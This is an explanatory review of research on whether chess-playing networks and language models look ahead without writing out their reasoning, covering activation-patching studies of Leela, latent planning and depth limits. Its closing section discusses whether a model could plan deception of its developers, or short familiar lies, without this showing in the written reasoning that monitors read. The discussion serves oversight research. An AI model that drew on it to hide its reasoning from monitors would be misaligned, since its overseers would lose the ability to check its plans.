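A quiet sacrifice gives up material without a check or a capture, so its purpose becomes clear only on later moves. An altered board differs from the original in one detail that decides whether the move works. In the mate in two that began with Qxc1+, for example, moving White's pawn from h2 to h3 would give the king an escape square, and the queen sacrifice would fail.

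Recall can't explain how well gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct plays, because it kept playing well in games that had reached positions never seen online. The chat models that Pleiss and colleagues tested did no better than random on boards with randomly placed pieces, which fits recognition better than lookahead. But a model that looks ahead would also play badly if it misread the board, and chat models probably do misread some FENs.

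There is less evidence on sacrifices and long lines. In one of Carlini's games, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct made an unsound rook sacrifice, which suggests that it played a familiar idea without checking that it worked. No one seems to have tested general-purpose models separately on quiet sacrifices. On mates in three to eight, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct showed no clear sign of a sharp limit.

Carlini gave gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct false game histories, which changed the earlier moves but led to the same position. This comes closest to a test with altered boards. A model that looked ahead from a correct board should have been unaffected, but gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played much worse, perhaps because it lost track of the board. No one seems to have published a test of the model on pairs of nearly identical positions, though one would have been easy to run.

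Two observations count more directly against lookahead. Chat models often failed to block in tic-tac-toe, which requires looking only two turns ahead. Slatton also noticed that when gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct blundered, it could predict the reply that punished the blunder. If it had predicted that reply before choosing its move and acted on the prediction, it would not have blundered. Slatton's observation is only an anecdote, however, and the reply is easier to predict once the bad move is in the game record.

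Recognition fits the behaviour best, but lookahead could still contribute in some positions. Moves alone probably can't show whether it does, so researchers have also examined how much a network can compute before it moves and what it represents during that computation.

### How much can happen before the move

The limit on a model's opaque serial depth grows slowly with the model's size. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a bound of 4,490 steps for the version of Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters, and only about 2.6 times that for the version with 27 billion. Much of the extra size goes into wider layers, which add little depth because a circuit can add numbers in pairs, summing 1,024 numbers in only ten rounds.

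This limit still seems to apply to newer models. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version of the measure with stricter rules about which outputs count as readable. It finds that, across models with public weights, depth by this measure closely follows the number of layers, with some exceptions, and has grown slowly in recent years. It also quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, though outsiders can't check this.

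The extra passes for the later tokens of a move add little, since the first token usually determines which piece will move. The model can also use results it computed at earlier tokens. For example, while processing White's tenth move, it might compute that Black is threatening the queen, then use this result at later tokens. This works even if the model keeps nothing between requests, because processing the same text again produces the same intermediate results.

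This stored work lets the model examine more possibilities, but it doesn't allow a longer chain of reasoning. A result from layer 19 can feed only layer 20 and above, even if the model uses it many tokens later. Earlier tokens also lack information about the current position. In a game record, the position is complete only when the opponent's last move appears, so any earlier work on it relies on guessing that move. In a FEN, Black's back row comes first, so the model processes those tokens without information about the other rows.

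A model that reads a game record also needs some of its layers to work out where the pieces are. In Karvonen's small chess models, the layer three quarters of the way through represented the board most accurately. If large models are similar, perhaps a quarter of their layers remain after that point, although they could begin to choose a move before working out the whole position.

### Strong play without search

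Ruoss and colleagues tested how well a transformer can learn to reproduce a chess engine's evaluations without searching. They took about 530 million positions from 10 million human games on Lichess and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in every position. They then trained transformers with up to 270 million parameters to predict the resulting 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning.

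The network doesn't name a move. It receives a position $s$, in FEN, and one legal move $a$, and it outputs an estimate $\hat{Q}(s,a)$ of the chance of winning after that move. A program repeats this for every legal move and plays the one with the highest estimate:

$$\hat{a}(s) = \underset{a}{\arg\max}\ \hat{Q}(s,a)$$

The standard model from Ruoss and colleagues runs one forward pass for each legal move, or about 30 in a typical position. They also trained a version that outputs a move in a single pass, which is closer to how a language model plays. In a comparison of small networks, the single-pass version solved 65.7% of puzzles, against 83.3% for the standard version. They attribute most of the gap to training data, since the single-pass version learned from only the best move in each position and the standard version from an estimate for every legal move.

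They compared their networks with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct and with two engines that learned by self-play, DeepMind's AlphaZero and the open-source Leela Chess Zero. Each of these engines has a *policy network*, which suggests moves and normally guides a search. The ratings are from games against bots on Lichess:

| Player | Search | Rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | no | 1,755 | 66.5% |
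| AlphaZero, policy network only | no | – | 56.1% |
| Ruoss and colleagues, 9 million parameters | no | 2,054 | 88.9% |
| Ruoss and colleagues, 270 million parameters | no | 2,299 | 95.4% |
| Leela, policy network only | no | 2,224 | 88.6% |
| Leela with search | yes | 2,620 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per legal move | yes | 2,713 | 99.8% |

gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct solved more puzzles than AlphaZero's policy network, even though that network was trained only on chess. Ruoss and colleagues warn that the players differ in training and input, so this result doesn't show that the language model is better at tactics in general. The language model still solved far fewer puzzles than even their smallest network.

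Recall can't explain these networks' results, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data. Whether the networks use recognition or lookahead is harder to determine. A network could learn which features of a position go with a high estimate from Stockfish without representing any of the moves that Stockfish examined. The training data also contained the results of Stockfish's lookahead. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), a paper by Leela's developers, describes the work as distilling a search-based algorithm into a transformer. In contrast, a language model trained on human games gets only the moves that people chose after their own, much weaker calculations.

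Ruoss and colleagues also varied the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters fixed. Puzzle accuracy was 54.7% with two layers, 40.5% with four, 79.5% with eight, 81.3% with sixteen and 79.5% with thirty-two. They suggest that extra layers may let a network carry out the repeated steps of a search, but they could also help it recognise more complicated features. The dip at four layers suggests that some of the differences are due to chance in training.

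In winning positions, the networks sometimes played as if they had no plan. One chose a mate in five over a mate in three because both fell into the highest of the 128 bands used for the estimates. It could then choose a different route to mate on the next turn and never finish the game. To prevent this in games on Lichess, the researchers let Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves whenever all five were almost certain wins. The Lichess ratings therefore reflect a little help from search in positions that were already won.

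### Future moves inside Leela

The best evidence of lookahead in a single pass comes from Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They studied a version of Leela's policy network with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. The network treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so researchers can examine what it computes for any square.

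The test used about 22,500 puzzles, chosen from 900,000 Lichess puzzles because Leela solved them but a smaller version did not. In one of these, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and White's rook mates on h4. Each player's turn counts as a move, so the rook's move is the third. If Leela looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its decision to play the knight to g6.

To test this, they used *activation patching*, which replaces part of a network's internal activity with the corresponding activity from a run on a different input. They changed a single piece or square on the board, choosing changes that greatly affected Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the smaller network's. This is a more precise version of the altered-board test. They then ran Leela on the original position but, at one layer, replaced the activity for one square with that square's activity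 from the altered board.

At layer 10, patching the destination square of the third move reduced the odds of the correct first move by enough that it would lower a 50% probability to 13%. On average, patching the most influential of the 61 squares with no special role would lower it only to about 37%.

Transformers move information between tokens through *attention heads*, and one head in layer 12 often carried this information from the third move's destination to the first move's. In more than 10% of puzzles, setting that one connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million in the network, was enough to cut a 50% probability to 18% or less. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections together had much less effect.

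Other heads follow the way a particular type of piece moves. When the third move was a knight move, for instance, the researchers blocked the knight heads from carrying information out of the knight's destination square. In 60% of the puzzles with longer solutions, blocking the heads for the relevant piece had an effect at least as large as a drop from 50% to 18%. This suggests that the network uses these heads to compute what the piece could do from its new square.

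Finally, they trained a probe to predict the third move. Given the destination $t_1$ of the first move, it estimates the probability that the third move's destination $t_3$ is square $y$:

$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \text{softmax}_y\left(h_y^{T} U^{T} V h_{t_1} + c\right)$$

Here $h_y$ is the network's activity for square $y$, and the probe learns $U$, $V$ and $c$. A second probe of the same kind finds the square the piece comes from. The destination probe was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network.

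### Objections and follow-ups

Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that were likely to require lookahead, and they don't claim that Leela uses it in every position. Their filter also favoured sacrifices. The opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original set. The effects were weaker in the other selected puzzles.

The opponent's reply had no comparable effect, which is also odd because calculating the later move would have to include that reply. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may usually have been obvious. Alternatively, the network may have learned to recognize a knight move to g6 and a rook move to h4 as parts of one attacking pattern. It would then represent the later move without calculating the moves that lead to it.

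*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to longer lines. A probe could still recover some information about the player's fourth move, the seventh turn in the sequence, though with low accuracy. The size of the effects depended heavily on the pattern of squares involved and on whether the line ended in mate. The head in layer 12 responded to similar patterns at different points in a line, which would be surprising if the network had only memorised particular combinations.

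Cruz also tested 609 positions in which Leela was almost evenly divided between two good moves. Disrupting the square of the later move in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other line. This suggests that Leela compares lines, a possibility Jenner and colleagues had not tested. But Cruz concludes that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

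A network can also find the correct move but play a different one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) converted the activity at each layer of the same network into a choice of move. They found 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", in which an intermediate layer chose the correct move but the final output did not. Of these, 87.3% involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. The signs of lookahead that Jenner and colleagues had found were still present in these puzzles.

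Sandmann and colleagues attribute the forgetting to a preference for safe play in the last layers. When they reduced the influence of the opponent's threats on the network's choice of move, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. But aggressive moves are often correct in puzzles, and about three quarters of the correct moves in this set were checks. The adjusted network also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the adjustment may have encouraged aggressive moves generally as well as restoring answers that the network had already found.

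Their strongest evidence comes from cutting the connection in layer 12. In forgotten puzzles that showed signs of lookahead and where the correct move ranked first just before the final layer, the cut removed that move from first place 29.9% of the time. The move's ranking therefore often depended on information about the future, although in most cases the move stayed first without the connection. This complicates the prediction about sacrifices, because a model that misses a sacrifice may still have represented the winning line.

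### From Leela to language models

These experiments are good evidence that a network can learn to use future moves within a single pass. They don't show that a general-purpose model does so, and Jenner and colleagues say that their results allow no immediate conclusions about language models.

Leela had several advantages over language models in learning to look ahead. It was trained to match the results of a search through future moves, so representing those moves helped it predict the results. It receives the complete board, with a token for each square, and every square can exchange information with every other at every layer. A language model has to reconstruct the board from text and can pass information only from earlier tokens to later ones. It also learns chess as a tiny part of predicting text, so better recognition of ordinary moves may reduce its errors more than lookahead would.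 Human games contain some sequences that the players calculated, so training on them still encourages lookahead, but less than Leela's training did.

No one seems to have published a study that looks for representations of future chess moves inside a general-purpose model. Researchers could repeat the experiment on a model with public weights if it solved enough puzzles without reasoning. They would first have to find where the model represents the board, since its tokens don't correspond to squares. They could then copy internal activity from one position to a nearly identical one and test whether a later move in the solution affects the first.

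In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if an internal representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word and also shapes the text leading up to it. In chess, a representation of a later move must help cause the move that prepares for it. A probe that predicts the model's later moves wouldn't be enough to show this, because output can be predictable without planning. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that prints 0, 2, 4, 6. The later moves of a familiar opening can be predictable for the same reason.

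### Planning without writing in general-purpose models

Outside chess, Hanna and Ameisen found a simple form of this planning in Qwen-3 models. They gave the models text such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to choose "an" because the next word will be "accountant". The 14-billion-parameter model reliably chose "an", while the smallest versions always wrote "a". Switching off the internal features for "accountant" made "an" less likely, and strengthening them in models that had failed made "an" more likely.

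This is planning one word ahead. For longer plans, Hanna and Ameisen cite a study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku by Lindsey and colleagues (2025). After a line ending in "grab it", the model represented "rabbit" before writing the next line, and changing that representation changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites this result as evidence against the view that such models can look only one token ahead. When Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models on rhyming couplets, the larger ones rhymed more than half the time but seldom shaped the line around the planned rhyme.

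Writing towards a rhyme is easier than looking ahead in chess, because the model chooses every word leading up to the rhyme, while in chess the next move is made by an opponent who is trying to spoil the plan.

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, measured how many dependent steps models can manage before they answer. Their task uses a network in which several branches of equal length lead away from a starting point. Suppose one branch runs from S through A and B to C, and another from S through D and E to F. If the target is F, the model has to answer D, the first point after S on the branch to F. Neither A nor D is next to the target, so the model must trace the connections back from F through E to D. With two branches, a random guess is right half the time.

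These are the longest branches on which each model did better than chance:

| Model | Training | Longest branch |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer (1.6 million parameters) | Trained only on this task | 3 |
| GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B | Fine-tuned on this task | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | A few examples in the prompt | 7 |

GPT-5.4 might do better with fine-tuning, which OpenAI doesn't offer for it. Some models fine-tuned on branches of five could also solve branches of up to eight, although training directly on six or more failed. When Xu and colleagues let models write out the steps, the models learned to solve branches of twenty after only 20 training updates.

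These numbers don't show how many chess moves a model can look ahead. Each point on a branch has only one continuation, while a chess position has about 30 legal moves, so three turns can be played in about 27,000 ways. A model also needed to clearly beat chance for only one number of branches, so a score of seven doesn't mean that GPT-5.4 can reliably plan seven steps.

The results also don't establish a fixed limit for transformers. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which small transformers carried out at least 15 steps after training on a mixture of easy and hard examples. In their own experiments, each model trained on problems of a single length and had to find the whole method at once. They conclude that finding such a method is harder than carrying it out. Ordinary text contains problems of many lengths, so a general-purpose model might have more chances to build up a longer method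 than these models had.

### From chess to hidden planning

Developers who monitor written reasoning want to know whether a model could plan something harmful without writing it down. Chess gives some reason for concern, because gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct made competent strategic choices in new positions, against opponents trying to beat it, without writing any analysis. A model that writes no reasoning may therefore still be pursuing an effective strategy. Leela also learned to use future moves without anyone programming it to, which makes it harder to rule out similar mechanisms in other networks.

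But chess is unusually favourable to immediate play. The internet contains enormous numbers of move-by-move records of games, many by strong players. Chess also has fixed rules, a fully visible board and few possible moves each turn. There is no comparable archive of AI systems deceiving their developers over weeks, and a system trying to avoid detection would have to guess what its overseers know and how they might respond. Such a plan would probably involve unfamiliar situations, and chat models' immediate moves are worst in unfamiliar chess positions.

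These differences make it less likely that a model could form a long, original plan without written reasoning. They offer less reassurance about short, familiar forms of deception. Training text contains many examples of people lying, flattering and changing the subject, so a model might recognise when one of these would work, much as it recognises a good developing move. It could do this without lookahead, and its written reasoning might not reveal the deception.

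The limits on hidden computation also depend on how developers build their models. Some experimental designs feed a model's internal activity back into its first layer without turning it into words, so a chain of reasoning can continue for many passes. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, opaque serial depth grows no faster than $(L + T)\log D$ in networks with recurrent layers, which carry information from one token to the next, so the limit can rise in proportion to the length of the text. Sheffield and colleagues want developers to report this depth, which they can calculate before training begins. If such designs became common, we could infer little from today's transformers about how far ahead the new models could plan without writing.
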